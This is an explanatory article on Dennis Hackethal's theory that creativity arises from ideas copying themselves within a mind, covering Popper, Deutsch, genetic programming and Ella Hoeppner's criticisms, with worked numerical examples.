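# Dennis Hackethal's program to code creativity as the evolution of ideas

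## The starting point in 2019: Popper, Deutsch and the limits of evolutionary programs

In 2019, Dennis Hackethal, a software engineer in Silicon Valley, set out an approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI) on the podcast "Artificial Creativity". The aim is to write a program that creates knowledge as people do, so that it could come up with an explanation for a problem nobody has solved.

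The podcast *Artificial Creativity* takes its name from chapter 7 of *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), a book by the physicist David Deutsch. In the podcast, Hackethal says that anyone who wants to build AGI has to "understand how knowledge is created". In *Why Worrying About AI Is Racist*, Lövgren, the host of another podcast, introduced Hackethal as an "intelligence researcher" and discussed the same topics with him: how knowledge grows, how AGI differs from AI, and what is wrong with current research. Hackethal's answers draw mainly on Deutsch, on the philosopher Karl Popper and on the biologist Richard Dawkins.

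### Conjecture and criticism

Popper's theory of knowledge, critical rationalism, is that knowledge grows by guessing and removing errors, never by proof or accumulated support. It answers an old problem with induction, the step from observed cases to a general rule. As David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century, seeing white swans, however many, does not logically justify concluding that all swans are white. Yet philosophers had long taken induction to be the method of science, and if they were right, science rested on a fallacy.

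Popper responded to the problem of induction by denying that science uses induction at all. Nielson and Elton (2021), in *Induction, Popper, and machine learning*, illustrate his alternative with the planet Mercury, whose orbit did not quite follow Newton's laws. Einstein conjectured a new theory, which disagreed with Newton's about where stars near the sun should appear during an eclipse. Arthur Eddington's expedition checked, and the result counted against Newton's theory. It was then rational to continue with Einstein's theory because it had survived the test, although nobody had shown it to be true or even probable. Scientists didn't need thousands of observations of Mercury to start looking for a new theory, because one observation that conflicts with the current theory is enough.

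Much of this relies on the fact that a single black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, while no number of white swans can verify it. Molnar (2021), in the philosophy master's thesis *The Replicator Theory of Knowledge*, adds that for Popper even observation depends on prior theory, because nobody could interpret what they saw without some background assumptions. The mind therefore starts with inborn expectations and corrects them, rather than starting as a blank slate.

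Popper noticed that Darwin's theory works this way too. The French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck thought that giraffes stretched their necks and their offspring inherited the longer necks, which would mean that the environment directs how animals change. In Darwin's theory, variation comes first and the environment only selects among the variants. On Popper's view, induction repeats Lamarck's mistake because it treats knowledge as something already present in experience that the mind only has to absorb.

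### Replicators and memes

Dawkins supplied the modern form of the Darwinian half. In *The Selfish Gene* (1976), the unit of selection is the gene, which is a replicator, meaning anything that causes copies of itself to be made. Copying sometimes goes wrong, and the errors occur regardless of whether they help. Variants that are copied more often become more common. The organism's welfare matters only so far as it affects the copying, so a trait can spread even if it harms the organism. The usual example is the peacock's tail, which makes the bird easier for predators to catch.

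Anything that gets copied with occasional errors will evolve if the errors change how often it gets copied, whether or not it is made of DNA. Dawkins applied this principle to culture and coined the word "meme" for an idea that spreads from person to person, such as a tune or a recipe.

Deutsch then defined knowledge in these terms. In Molnar's restatement, knowledge is information which, once embodied in a suitable physical system, tends to stay there and helps cause its own copying, while most variants of it do not. Working genes and good scientific theories both fit this definition, since a random change to either will almost certainly make it work less well. The definition does not require belief or justification, so it allows for knowledge in a genome, which has no beliefs. In 2020, Hackethal added his own conjecture that ideas also copy themselves within a single mind.

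### Deutsch on people and AGI

Deutsch set out his case about AGI in an essay for the magazine *Aeon*, "How close are we to creating artificial intelligence?", which the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in shorter form. The essay begins by arguing from physics that a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can emulate, in as much detail as one likes, anything the laws of physics require a physical object to do. Brains are physical objects, so some program must be able to do what a brain does, and AGI is therefore possible.

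According to Deutsch, only human brains create new explanations, which they do by conjecture and criticism. He calls people universal explainers because he thinks they can create any explanation that can be created. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, the interviewer challenged this claim by pointing out that more than a fifth of Americans score at the lowest level in an adult literacy survey, where people fail at tasks such as finding the expiry date on a driving licence. It is hard to see how they could explain quantum computing. Deutsch's argument rests on the brain being a universal computer. If every healthy brain can run any program, then people differ only in their software, which can change. The claim would then be about what people could come to explain, which literacy scores don't directly test, though they don't support the claim either.

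In 2012 Deutsch judged that AGI research had made no progress in six decades and that the obstacle was bad philosophy. In his view, most researchers believed in induction and so pictured a mind as a device for turning experiences and rewards into ideas. He compared this to treating infections by balancing the bodily humours, and concluded that building AGI is "a matter of philosophy, not computer science or neurophysiology". He returned to the theme in 2019, the year of Hackethal's early episodes. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (Deutsch 2019), he urged that an AGI be left free to conjecture.

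The podcast's rejection of neuroscience and of narrow AI, meaning programs built for particular tasks, follows from these premises. If computation is universal, the same program can run on neurons or on silicon, so a description of the neurons is a description of the hardware. In the notes to a September 2020 episode about the brain-implant company Neuralink, Hackethal lists an article about a man with fluid in place of much of his brain, presumably to suggest that minds depend only loosely on anatomy. But the argument has a gap, because universality also implies that a sufficiently detailed simulation of a brain would include the mind's program, whether or not anyone understood it. Such a simulation would not explain the program, though, which is what Hackethal wants to do.

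The case against narrow AI also needs the premise that creativity is all-or-nothing. *The Critical Rationalist View on Artificial Intelligence* says that an entity either is a universal knowledge creator or it is not, and that a dog, which is not, creates no knowledge and only runs routines that came from biological evolution. If that is right, a better chess program is no closer to AGI than a worse one, and researchers cannot approach AGI through gradual improvements. There is a precedent in computing, where adding a few operations can make a simple machine universal, and Deutsch has a chapter on such jumps. But theorems establish exactly what a universal computer can do, and nobody has an equivalent theorem for explanation, so the all-or-nothing premise remains a conjecture.

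Deutsch argued that humans can create explanations and apes cannot, so the information that makes the difference must lie in the small part of human DNA that chimpanzees lack. He drew the hopeful conclusion that programmers may be a single idea away from AGI. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet* pointed out a flaw in this argument. Intelligence might need four components, of which chimpanzees already have three. The missing one could be small, but a programmer who had it would still have to build the other three.

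### How an evolutionary algorithm works

At first glance, evolutionary algorithms look like just what a Popperian would want. These programs vary candidate solutions and keep those that score best on a given test. When the candidates are themselves programs, the technique is called genetic programming. Its best-known champion is the computer scientist John Koza, who began work on it in the 1980s.

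Suppose, for example, that a programmer has measured results of 1, 3, 7 and 13 when x is 0, 1, 2 and 3, and wants a formula that produces them. The algorithm can build formulas from x, the number 1, addition and multiplication. It starts by generating a few at random. It then runs each formula on the four inputs and scores it by adding up how far its outputs are from the measurements, so a lower score is better.

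| Round | Candidate | Outputs for x = 0, 1, 2, 3 | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 20 |
| 1 | x + 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 14 |
| 1 | x + x | 0, 2, 4, 6 | 12 |
| 1 | x × x | 0, 1, 4, 9 | 10 |
| 2 | x + (x × x) | 0, 2, 6, 12 | 4 |
| 3 | (x + 1) + (x × x) | 1, 3, 7, 13 | 0 |

After the opening round, the algorithm discards the two worst formulas and breeds from the others. Crossover puts a piece of one survivor into another. In this case, x × x replaces the second x in x + x, and the error falls to 4. Mutation changes a piece at random. Most mutations make the formula worse, and the next round of scoring removes them, but one turns the first x into x + 1, and the formula fits. A real run differs mostly in size. MIT Technology Review's *Origin of the Patents* (2001) describes Koza starting with about half a million random programs, a "primordial ooze", and letting them die off,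 mutate and crossbreed on a cluster of a thousand computers until one solved the problem or came close.

The programmer gave the algorithm a good deal of knowledge, though not the formula itself. Some of that knowledge is in the representation, the set of parts from which candidates are made. Without multiplication, every formula the algorithm can build in the toy case describes a straight line, and no straight line passes through the four points. With a ready-made block for "x times x, plus x", the algorithm would find the formula almost immediately.

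More of it is in the fitness function, the test that scores the formulas. The programmer had to have the right answers beforehand and choose a score that gives credit for being nearly right. With a bare pass or fail, all four opening formulas would have failed, and the algorithm would have had no basis for breeding from x × x instead of from 1.

Deutsch's example is a robot that learns to walk this way. Typically, the evolving "genome" is a list of numbers that sets how strongly the robot's sensors act on its motors, and the score depends on how fast and how straight it moves. Deutsch doubts claims like the one Discover magazine made about a similar animated figure, that "it evolved the capacity for walking on its own". People who understand legs and motors choose what the numbers control and what counts as progress, and they commonly adjust both after a run fails. The knowledge of how to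 walk may therefore have come from them, and the algorithm may only have filled in the settings they left open.

Bruce Nielson, the first author of the 2021 paper on induction, objects that Deutsch's own definition of knowledge seems to include the robot's walking program. *Deutsch's Theory of Knowledge*, an episode of The Theory of Anything, a podcast on which Nielson speaks, gives the name "two sources hypothesis" to the view that only natural selection and human minds create knowledge. A sequel, *The Constructor Theory of Knowledge*, argues that the walking program is adapted information that causes itself to remain so, which is how Deutsch defines knowledge. Nielson and Elton go further and count any process that generates variants and keeps the better ones as creating knowledge, which would include route-finding programs and the training of neural networks.

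This quarrel is partly over a word and partly over how much of a result was already in the set-up. Deutsch shows where such knowledge can go unnoticed, but he doesn't measure how much there is. In the toy case, most of the result was already there, but the formula was not.

Deutsch's argument is stronger when the goal is a new explanation. A programmer can completely specify a temperature converter because the right output for every input is known. In the full *Aeon* essay, Deutsch argues that nobody can do the same for a program meant to explain dark matter, since anyone who could list the acceptable explanations would already have created them. Evolutionary algorithms face the same problem, because breeding programs toward general intelligence requires judges to score them, and those judges "need to have the target ability themselves".

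Readers in the LessWrong discussion were not persuaded. One proposed generating hypotheses at random and checking each against the existing data, which requires no judge with a mind. Another replied that going through every possible hypothesis is hopeless in practice, and that a faster search requires a way to identify, at each step, which failed explanation is more promising. This is the pass-or-fail problem from the toy case on a vast scale. A third commenter objected that blind evolution produced general intelligence in humans without an examiner, which is probably the hardest point for Deutsch to answer.

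Brett Hall, an ally of Deutsch who lectures on his books, replies in *If You Can’t Program It, You Haven’t Understood It* that evolutionary algorithms are not natural selection in a computer. Nobody has yet programmed artificial entities that keep evolving toward greater complexity under real environmental pressure. Hall concludes that biologists do not fully understand evolution, following Deutsch's maxim that if you can't program something, you haven't understood it. This is a problem for Deutsch's allies, because a plan to explain the mind by evolution then relies on a theory that is unfinished by their own standard.

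### The 2019 episodes

The Darwinian reading of Popper was already present in Hackethal's episode notes from 2019, which are mostly reading lists. The notes for "How Do We Know?" (14 May) pair Popper's essay "Back to the Presocratics" with four chapters of *The Beginning of Infinity*, on explanation, biological adaptation, memes, and how creativity evolved.

Two episodes that rely heavily on video followed within about a month. One cites Deutsch on the universality of computation and on artificial creativity, and lists Clojure and QuickCheck for further reading. Clojure is a programming language in which programs have the same form as the data they work on, which makes it easy to write programs that build or alter other programs. QuickCheck is a testing library. Its user states a general property, such as that reversing a list twice gives back the original list, and QuickCheck generates random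 inputs to look for one that breaks it. This is very close to Popper's picture, because the property is a universal claim that a single counterexample refutes but no number of passed tests can prove. The episode's notes describe no code and don't explain how Hackethal used the two tools. The other episode draws on Deutsch's chapter about the evolution of creativity.

The reading list for a short question-and-answer episode on 17 June covered Popper's idea of verisimilitude, or closeness to the truth, his warning against confusing it with probability, and his own discussion of the problems with the notion. A theory of error correction needs a way to describe how a false theory can be closer to the truth than the one it replaced. Newton's theory, for example, is strictly speaking false, yet engineers build with it. The 9 July episode, "Problems", returned to the start of the cycle, with Deutsch's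 opening chapter and Popper on the Greek philosopher Xenophanes.

The next episode took on evolutionary algorithms directly. Its list includes the *Aeon* essay, chapter 7 of *The Beginning of Infinity*, Hall's commentary on that chapter, which Hackethal recommends for "remaining problems with evolutionary algorithms", and two chapters of Koza's book *Genetic Programming* (1992). In chapter 9, "Nonrandomness of Genetic Programming", Koza argues that the method finds solutions far more often than blind sampling of the same space of programs would. This is a reasonable response to the charge that the algorithm merely gets lucky, but it doesn't address Deutsch's objection, which is about who supplied the space of programs and the measure used to score them.

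Chapter 28, the more interesting choice, is about programs that nobody wrote and that copy themselves. In a paper with the same title as the chapter, *Spontaneous emergence of self-replicating and evolutionarily self-improving computer programs*, Koza (1994) reports starting with primitive elements that could only stick to one another. These gave rise to programs that could reproduce alone, programs that could reproduce by combining parts from two parents, and programs that improved through evolution. The programs were replicators in Dawkins's sense because they did their own copying, whereas in ordinary genetic programming the programmer's loop copies whichever candidates score well. Koza still chose the elements and the rules for combining them, so Deutsch's question about how much the programmer contributed applies here too.

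## The 2020 theory: ideas that copy themselves inside one mind

In 2020, Hackethal proposed that ideas copy themselves inside a single human mind, as Koza's programs did inside a computer, and that this is why people are creative. Hackethal calls the proposal the neo-Darwinian theory of the mind, after the modern, gene-based version of Darwin's theory. For an explanation, Hackethal refers podcast listeners to the book *A Window on Intelligence*, published in March 2020, and to an interview about the book on Lövgren's podcast "Do Explain".

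### How the theory works

Ella Hoeppner, a software engineer and independent AGI researcher, discussed the theory with Hackethal for some time before writing a critique of it. *Some Criticisms of the Neo-Darwinian Theory of the Mind* (Hoeppner, 2021) begins by describing an idea as a replicator that competes with other ideas for prevalence in the mind. In this theory, an idea copies itself, so a mind tends to hold many copies of the same idea. Most copies are exact, but occasionally one differs slightly. The altered copy is a new idea, which may spread better or worse than the original. The ideas that copy themselves most successfully survive, and the most prevalent ones shape what the person thinks.

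All this happens below the level of deliberate thought. Someone working on a problem notices guesses and objections to them, but not the copying. In the theory, the guesses and objections emerge from the competition among ideas, much as eyes and wings emerged from genes competing only to be copied.

The theory adds to Popper mainly by proposing a source for conjectures. Popper wrote a great deal about how to test guesses, but he left it to psychology to explain how new ideas occur to people. A programmer has to answer that question, because a program that creates knowledge must get its guesses from somewhere. Hackethal proposes that they are copying errors. Hoeppner rejects the theory as a whole but accepts that it explains how conjecture can occur, and he compares the errors to genetic mutations. Hackethal's answer also fits Popper's objection to Lamarck, since the error comes first and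 the mind finds out afterwards whether the result is any good.

Most copying errors will not be useful, though. In *A Window on Intelligence*, Hackethal calls a program well adapted to its problem when few changes would improve it and most would make it worse. If the same is true of a good idea, then most miscopied versions of it are worse than the original, and a mind has to produce and lose many bad variants for every useful one. Biological evolution had enormous populations and billions of years to do this, but people sometimes solve a problem in seconds. So the theory seems to need either extremely fast copying or a way of varying ideas that does better than chance, and the second option would need its own explanation.

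### An example with two ideas

This example of competition for prevalence is this reference's own, not Hackethal's. Idea A starts with 100 copies and grows by 10% at each step, while idea B starts with 10 copies and grows by 30%.

| Step | Copies of A | Copies of B | B's share of all copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 9% |
| 7 | 195 | 63 | 24% |
| 13 | 345 | 303 | 47% |
| 14 | 380 | 394 | 51% |
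| 21 | 740 | 2,471 | 77% |
| 28 | 1,442 | 15,503 | 91% |

After t steps there are 100 × 1.1^t copies of A and 10 × 1.3^t copies of B. The two are equal when (1.3/1.1)^t = 10, which gives t ≈ 13.8, so B overtakes A at step 14. Starting A with 1,000 copies instead of 100 would only delay this to about step 28.

In the table, both ideas keep gaining copies, so A loses only its lead. But a mind has limited room. Suppose it can hold only 110 copies and discards the surplus at random after each step. B's share then follows the same path on average, but A falls from 100 copies at the start to about 54 at step 14 and about 9 at step 28. A still copies itself as often as before, but B copies itself faster and displaces it.

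B wins by spreading, whether or not it is true. It could be a better explanation than A, a catchy tune or a groundless worry. For the theory to account for knowledge, ideas that solve problems have to copy themselves more, on the whole, than ideas that don't. It isn't obvious that they do. A person comparing two explanations seems to choose the one that looks better, which is not necessarily the one with more copies. So looking better would somehow have to raise an idea's rate of copying. Hoeppner's most serious objection is about this link.

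The difference between how well an idea spreads and whether it is true may also be useful in psychotherapy. The book has a chapter called "A Programmer's View of Psychotherapy", and Lövgren, in *A Window on Intelligence, with Dennis Hackethal*, lists psychotherapy "as a software engineering problem" among the topics of the interview. If ideas persist because they copy well, a belief could keep making someone miserable for years, for the same reason that the peacock keeps its tail. Proving the belief false might well not get rid of it.

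### How it differs from meme theory

Hackethal's theory resembles Dawkins's account of memes, except that ideas copy themselves within one mind rather than between people. A joke that nobody ever tells fails as a meme, but in Hackethal's theory it could still be one of the most successful ideas in the mind of the person who thought of it.

Hackethal's theory also differs from that of the psychologist Gabora over what copies ideas. In *The Origin and Evolution of Culture and Creativity* (1997), Gabora points out that memes, unlike genes, do not come with instructions for their own replication. Gabora thinks brains replicate memes for them, and do it strategically. This is a problem for someone trying to write the program, because a brain that copies strategically already has some way to tell which ideas are worth copying, and that is a large part of what the programmer wanted to explain. Ideas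 that copy themselves don't need a brain to choose among them, but Hackethal then has to explain how an idea in a brain copies itself. Koza's experiments at least show that small programs in a computer can copy themselves.

Others have proposed that ideas evolve within one mind without being copied. *The Beer Can Theory of Creativity* gives the example of someone who thinks of a new way to climb a mountain, which leads by analogy to new ideas about lifting one's mood, or to an encounter with mountain plants and new ways to cook them. The ideas evolve as a single stream of thought, and each stage is no more a replica of the one before than your cat is a replica of the cat that jumped on the window sill a few minutes ago.

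The cat comparison works well against a theory in which a thought just persists and changes, but less well against Hackethal's, because there is only ever one cat, while his theory has many copies of an idea existing at the same time. The two views therefore differ on the factual question of whether a brain holds one version of an idea or a population of them. Counting the copies would settle it, but someone would first have to specify what a copy of an idea looks like in a brain.

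### Memory

Hackethal also applied the theory to memory in his September 2020 episode about Neuralink. In his view, a memory depends on an idea that keeps copying itself, whereas a computer stores a file by writing it somewhere and leaving it alone.

Dawkins named three properties that make a replicator successful: longevity (how long each copy lasts), fecundity (how often it gets copied) and copying fidelity (how accurate the copies are). Hackethal claimed in the episode that memories always depend on self-replicating ideas with high longevity, but withdrew this in the episode notes. A memory could be an idea with low longevity, as long as its fecundity and fidelity are high.

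Another invented example shows why the correction is right on the theory's own terms. Suppose a memory has 100 copies. At each step, half of them vanish and each survivor makes one new copy, which brings the total back to 100. Each original copy has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of lasting ten steps, but the memory still has 100 copies by then, so it has outlasted nearly all of the originals.

Whether it is still the same memory then depends on copying fidelity. If 99 in 100 new copies are accurate, and altered versions spread as well as the original, about 61 of the 100 copies still match the original after 100 steps. If only 90 in 100 are accurate, the expected number is less than one.

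Under this theory, people would forget something when its copies lose out to other ideas, as A did above, and misremember it when an altered version takes over. Both happen, but theories in which memories are stored records that fade or get rewritten also allow for them. Hackethal's theory would be more interesting if it predicted which memories go wrong and when, for example that a memory with many similar rivals changes faster than one with few.

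### How people came to be creative

Hackethal promised a "bold new explanation of how people evolved" on the back cover of the book. In Hoeppner's summary, the explanation starts with pre-human ancestors whose minds already contained ideas, which stayed much the same over an individual's lifetime. Then a genetic mutation allowed one or more of the ideas in a mind to replicate. Different kinds of replicators began to compete, and the competition eventually produced general intelligence.

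The story resembles that of the origin of life, in which the important event is the appearance of the first thing that can copy itself, and everything more complicated evolves from it. It also fits two of Deutsch's claims. A single mutation could fit into the small part of human DNA that chimpanzees lack. And since ideas either replicate or don't, there would be a sharp line between people and other animals, even if human intelligence then took a long time to develop.

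In *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch argues that creativity evolved because early humans used it mainly to acquire their group's memes, since a learner has to guess at the idea behind someone else's behaviour. This explains why creativity was useful, whereas Hackethal's account is about what changed in the brain, so both could be true. Deutsch's account could also explain why Hackethal's proposed mutation spread, because an ancestor whose replicating ideas made it a better learner would have had an advantage. Hoeppner, however, doubts that the first replicating ideas would have benefited their owner at all.

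The story has the same weakness as Deutsch's argument from chimpanzee DNA, because the mutation acted on a brain that could already hold ideas.

Lövgren's notes also list "why animals aren't intelligent or conscious" as a topic of the interview. Under the theory, animals aren't intelligent because the ideas in their minds don't replicate. It is harder to see how the theory supports the claim that they aren't conscious. Nothing about ideas copying, varying and competing implies that this process is enough to give a mind experiences, or that a mind needs it to have them, so the claim about consciousness needs a separate argument.

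### The book and its research program

*A Window on Intelligence* is a book for general readers, and the theory of creativity is only part of it. Its ten chapters go from the origin of computer programs through knowledge, universality and creativity to current research, psychotherapy and space travel. Hackethal (2025), in *Elliot Temple misquotes ‘A Window on Intelligence’*, reproduces the book's acknowledgements, in which he thanks Hoeppner and Bruce Nielson, among others, for criticizing parts of the book before publication, and Deutsch for answering questions over the years.

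The book's larger aim is to unify software engineering with reasoning in general. The first chapter defines a problem as a conflict between two ideas. For example, nineteenth-century navigators relied on printed tables of logarithms, and errors in them led to deaths. The conflict was between how accurate the tables were and how accurate they needed to be, and Charles Babbage designed a calculating machine to resolve it. In Hackethal's view, programmers solve problems by conjecture and criticism. He says this process is literally evolution, and that it "is creativity".

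In the chapter, Hackethal judges the results by a test that Deutsch applies to explanations. A good program is hard to vary while still solving its problem. Hackethal says that changing any part of such a program would break it. Taken literally, this is too strong, since a program runs the same after every variable is renamed. It is more plausible that most changes to how the program works would make it worse.

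This description of creativity differs from the neo-Darwinian theory. The programmer in chapter 1 eliminates bad guesses by criticizing them, whereas in the theory ideas disappear because others copy themselves more successfully. Hackethal needs this competition between ideas to give rise to criticism. Otherwise, the book contains two different accounts of how minds select ideas.

Hackethal also advertised the book as proposing "a research program for building truly intelligent software". If the theory is right, the programmer should build an environment in which ideas compete and copy themselves with occasional errors, instead of writing a fitness function. The programmer first has to decide how to represent an idea as data, what an idea does to get copied, and why solving a problem should help it get copied. The claim that ideas are replicators doesn't answer these questions, and a program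 built on the wrong answers might just fill up with whatever copies itself fastest.

Hackethal also discussed the risks of AGI in "Value Alignment", a 21-minute podcast episode from March 2020 that he describes as an impromptu one about how to ensure that an AGI does "the right thing". Lövgren's *Why Worrying About AI Is Racist, with Dennis Hackethal* lists AI risk among the topics of an earlier interview, and its title suggests the conclusion that an AGI would be a person and fearing it would be a form of prejudice. The theory gives a reason to doubt that a programmer could install permanent values in an AGI, because an installed value would be one more idea, which could miscopy or lose out to a rival. Parents have the same difficulty with children. But if ideas can win by spreading regardless of whether they are true or good, an AGI could come to hold dangerous ones, as people sometimes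 do, and it might think much faster than people. Someone could accept that AGIs would be persons with full rights and still worry about that.

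## Objections in 2020 and 2021: is copying needed, and where does criticism come from?

The most detailed criticism of the neo-Darwinian theory came from Ella Hoeppner, who shares most of its premises. Like Hackethal, she starts from Popper and Deutsch and wants to turn their philosophy into a program. In July 2020 she was the guest on "Theories of AGI", a two-hour episode of Hackethal's podcast in which the two criticized each other's theories. Hackethal introduced her as one of perhaps a handful of people in the world working on AGI whose approach nobody had refuted. They disagreed about the role of replicators in a theory of AGI. In January 2021 Hoeppner published a critique in which she argues that copying ideas wastes memory, would have harmed the first creature in which it happened, and doesn't explain criticism.

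### Copies or weights

Storing duplicate ideas looks wasteful to a programmer, because a second copy contains nothing that the first doesn't. Hoeppner proposes storing each idea once, along with a whole number she calls its weight, and adding one to the weight whenever the idea would have copied itself. She says the mind would behave exactly as before while using less memory.

Ideas A and B from the earlier example start with 100 and 10 copies and grow by 10% and 30% at each step. Instead of 110 copies, the mind now stores each idea once, with a weight of 100 for A and 10 for B. If each idea takes up 1,000 bits, the copies take up 110,000 bits and the weighted version takes up little more than 2,000. In both versions, the expected totals after one step are 110 and 13, and B overtakes A at step 14.

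New ideas can also arise at the same rate. Suppose one new copy in a hundred contains an error. The first step adds 13 copies on average, so the expected number of variants is 0.13. In the weighted version, the program makes a random draw for each unit it is about to add, and one time in a hundred it stores an altered idea with a weight of 1 instead, so the expected number is again 0.13. When room runs out, the program subtracts units at random and deletes any idea whose weight reaches zero.

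Biologists routinely do their sums this way. Iacovacci (2026), in *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference*, uses a standard equation for a population with mutation:

n_k(t+1) = Σ_j Q_jk w_j n_j(t)

Here n_j is the number of individuals of type j, w_j is the average number of offspring each leaves, and Q_jk is the fraction of those offspring that are of type k. The equation needs only a count for each type, because individuals of the same type are interchangeable.

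Copies of an idea might not be interchangeable. Suppose the mind has two halves with room for 55 copies each, and an idea can copy itself only within its own half. The 10 copies of B could start evenly divided or all in one half.

| Where B starts | B's share at step 0 | Step 14 | Step 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 copies in each half | 9% | 51% | 91% |
| 10 copies in one half | 9% | 35% | 48% |

Both rows have weights of 100 and 10, so a program that kept only those two numbers could not tell the rows apart. It would need separate weights for each half.

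The same trouble arises when copies meet different rivals. Harper (2009), in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic*, points out that how fast a type multiplies may depend on the whole mix of types around it. Weights can handle this if every copy faces the same mix. But if B copies itself quickly only next to a third idea, C, the program can't tell from the totals for B and C how many copies of B are next to a C. In the extreme case, it needs a record for every copy. Even then, all the records could point to a single stored version of the idea, so Hoeppner is right about the waste. But her claim that the two versions behave identically holds only if a copy's location doesn't matter.

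Hackethal had already replied to the objection in 2020, in a passage that Hoeppner quotes. He is "agnostic on the question of necessity", but thinks replication explains many things that would otherwise be harder to explain. Hoeppner answers that her version does whatever his does, and so explains just as much.

A better defence would start from what makes the weights increase. Hoeppner's program adds to an idea's weight whenever the idea would have copied itself, so something has to determine when that would happen. If ideas are small programs that copy themselves, as Koza's were, the computer could run A once and apply the result to all 100 copies. The weights would then be shorthand for self-copying. If the programmer instead writes a rule for raising weights, that rule is a fitness function, which Hackethal hoped to do without.

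In arguing that replicators aren't needed, Hoeppner relied on the psychologist Donald Campbell, who in 1960 described creativity as blind variation and selective retention. On her reading, an evolving system has to vary things and keep some of them, but it doesn't have to fill up with duplicates. The notes to "Theories of AGI" list simulated annealing, a search method that fits this description. The program holds one candidate solution and changes it at random. It keeps improvements and occasionally accepts a worse candidate to avoid getting stuck. It has no population, though it must hold on to the old candidate while it tries the new one. This supports Hoeppner's view of copying, but it doesn't show how to build a mind, because the programmer has to supply the way it scores candidates.

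### Copying in the brain

The claim that thoughts copy themselves inside one head is older than Hackethal's theory. The neuroscientist William Calvin proposed a mechanism in his 1996 book *The Cerebral Code*. *Competing for Consciousness* (Calvin 1998) describes cells in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, whose branches run sideways, skip their near neighbours and connect about half a millimetre away. Cells at that distance excite one another and tend to fire in sync. A firing pattern can then spread from one small hexagonal patch of cortex to the next, with occasional errors. Calvin compares a pattern to a tune and its territory to a choir, and a choice between an apple and a banana may depend on which fruit's pattern has the larger choir.

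In Calvin's account, copying takes milliseconds to seconds, which would make evolution fast enough for thought. His account also gives a case in which a weight equal to the number of copies does not determine how often an idea produces variants. Variants arise mostly at the edge of a territory, because a patch in the middle has six neighbours that keep it to the same pattern. A compact hexagon of 91 patches has 30 on its edge, while 13 separate groups of seven have 78. Both arrangements have a weight of 91, but the scattered idea would produce variants 2.6 times as often if every edge patch were equally prone to error.

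Calvin acknowledged that recording methods were too coarse to show how often the cortex works this way. *Copying and Evolution of Neuronal Topology* points out that Calvin's scheme passes on the firing of individual cells but doesn't explain how the connections between them get copied.

De Vladar and Szathmáry (2015), in *Neuronal boost to evolutionary dynamics*, assume that the brain can copy connections. In their model, many circuits attempt the same problem at once, and the more successful ones overwrite the others with slightly altered versions of themselves. Connections between cells that fire together also grow stronger. This combination solved problems more efficiently than mutation and selection alone, because learning steered new variants toward improvement. If a mind worked like this, fewer of its copying errors would be useless, which would help Hackethal's theory considerably.

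But de Vladar and Szathmáry score each circuit by how close its output comes to a target they supply, so their model has a fitness function too. They also assume infinitely many circuits and track only their proportions, much as Hoeppner does with weights.

### The first replicating idea

Hoeppner thinks the mutation that first let an idea replicate in a pre-human brain would have died out. A brain that had never held replicating ideas would probably have had no spare room for them, so the copies would have displaced ideas the animal needed. An idea that doubled at every step would fill a thousand places in ten steps. She compares this displacement to brain cancer.

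The harm would depend on how fast the idea copied itself and how far it could spread. Slow copying in a small part of the brain might do little damage, and a few duplicates could even protect a memory when cells die. Genomes offer a precedent, since nearly half of human DNA comes from stretches that copied themselves around the genome, and their hosts survived. A harmful trait can also spread by luck. Gabora and Kauffman (2016) mention in *Toward an Evolutionary-Predictive Foundation for Creativity* that biologists accept that small populations can settle on neutral or even damaging variants.

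But a trait that wrecked its owner's memory would be unlikely to survive by luck. Hackethal's account therefore requires a mild early form of replication that lasted until replicating ideas began to make their owners better learners. This problem does not prevent anyone from building an AGI, because a programmer can set aside as much memory as the experiment needs and start again if it fills up.

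### Where criticism comes from

Hoeppner's last objection matters most to a programmer. She accepts Popper's remark that criticism "invariably consists in pointing out some contradiction", and in her own theory of AGI, which she calls Claim-Theory-Problem (CTP) theory, she tries to explain how a mind finds contradictions.

Hoeppner's *CTP Theory* (2019) uses the example of a cat to explain how a program could find conflicts between ideas. "My cat is calico" and "my cat is male" are claims, or statements of fact. They conflict, but a computer comparing the two sentences would not detect the conflict. The mind also contains theories, which are functions that take in claims and return new ones. The theory "all calico cats are female" takes in "my cat is calico" and returns "my cat is female". A second theory, "if something is female, it isn't male", takes in that result and returns "my cat is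 not male". This is the exact negation of "my cat is male", so a mechanical check can detect it. Each derived claim includes a record of where it came from, so the program can trace the conflict back to the two original claims and the two theories, and at least one of those four must be wrong.

The mind then tries blind variations on its ideas. It is hard to know which changes to accept, because the easiest way to remove a contradiction is to throw an idea away. Astronomers who found that Mercury's orbit didn't fit Newton's theory could have dropped the theory, but they would have lost everything else it explained.

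Hoeppner's *The Current State of CTP Theory* (2020) deals with this by adding "requirements", which are demands for ideas of a certain kind, such as an idea that gives the position of Mars. The mind may discard an idea only if other ideas still meet every requirement it met. It could therefore discard Newton's theory once Einstein's was available. Hoeppner could not yet say what form requirements take or how a mind creates them.

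In February 2021, a month after criticizing Hackethal, Hoeppner published a more mathematical version, *Computationally Universal Inference Systems as a Model for General Intelligence*. In this model, the mind adds a guess, works out the consequences of all its ideas, and discards ideas until no contradiction follows. A mind could satisfy this rule by forgetting everything, and Hoeppner had no method for keeping the valuable ideas. She called finding one "the most important problem left to be solved in the field of AGI". Her rule of inference can run any program, so no general procedure can establish that a set of ideas will never produce a contradiction, for the same reason that none can tell whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. The mind would have to accept ideas provisionally and keep checking them, which fits Popper's philosophy.

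Hackethal's theory has the opposite gap, because it explains which ideas survive but not why a mind would look for contradictions or try to resolve them. Suppose a mind holds two conflicting ideas, "my cat is calico" and "my cat is male". If the second copies itself faster, it displaces the first, but it would displace "my cat is asleep" just as readily. If there were room for both conflicting ideas, they could both keep multiplying and nothing would detect the conflict.

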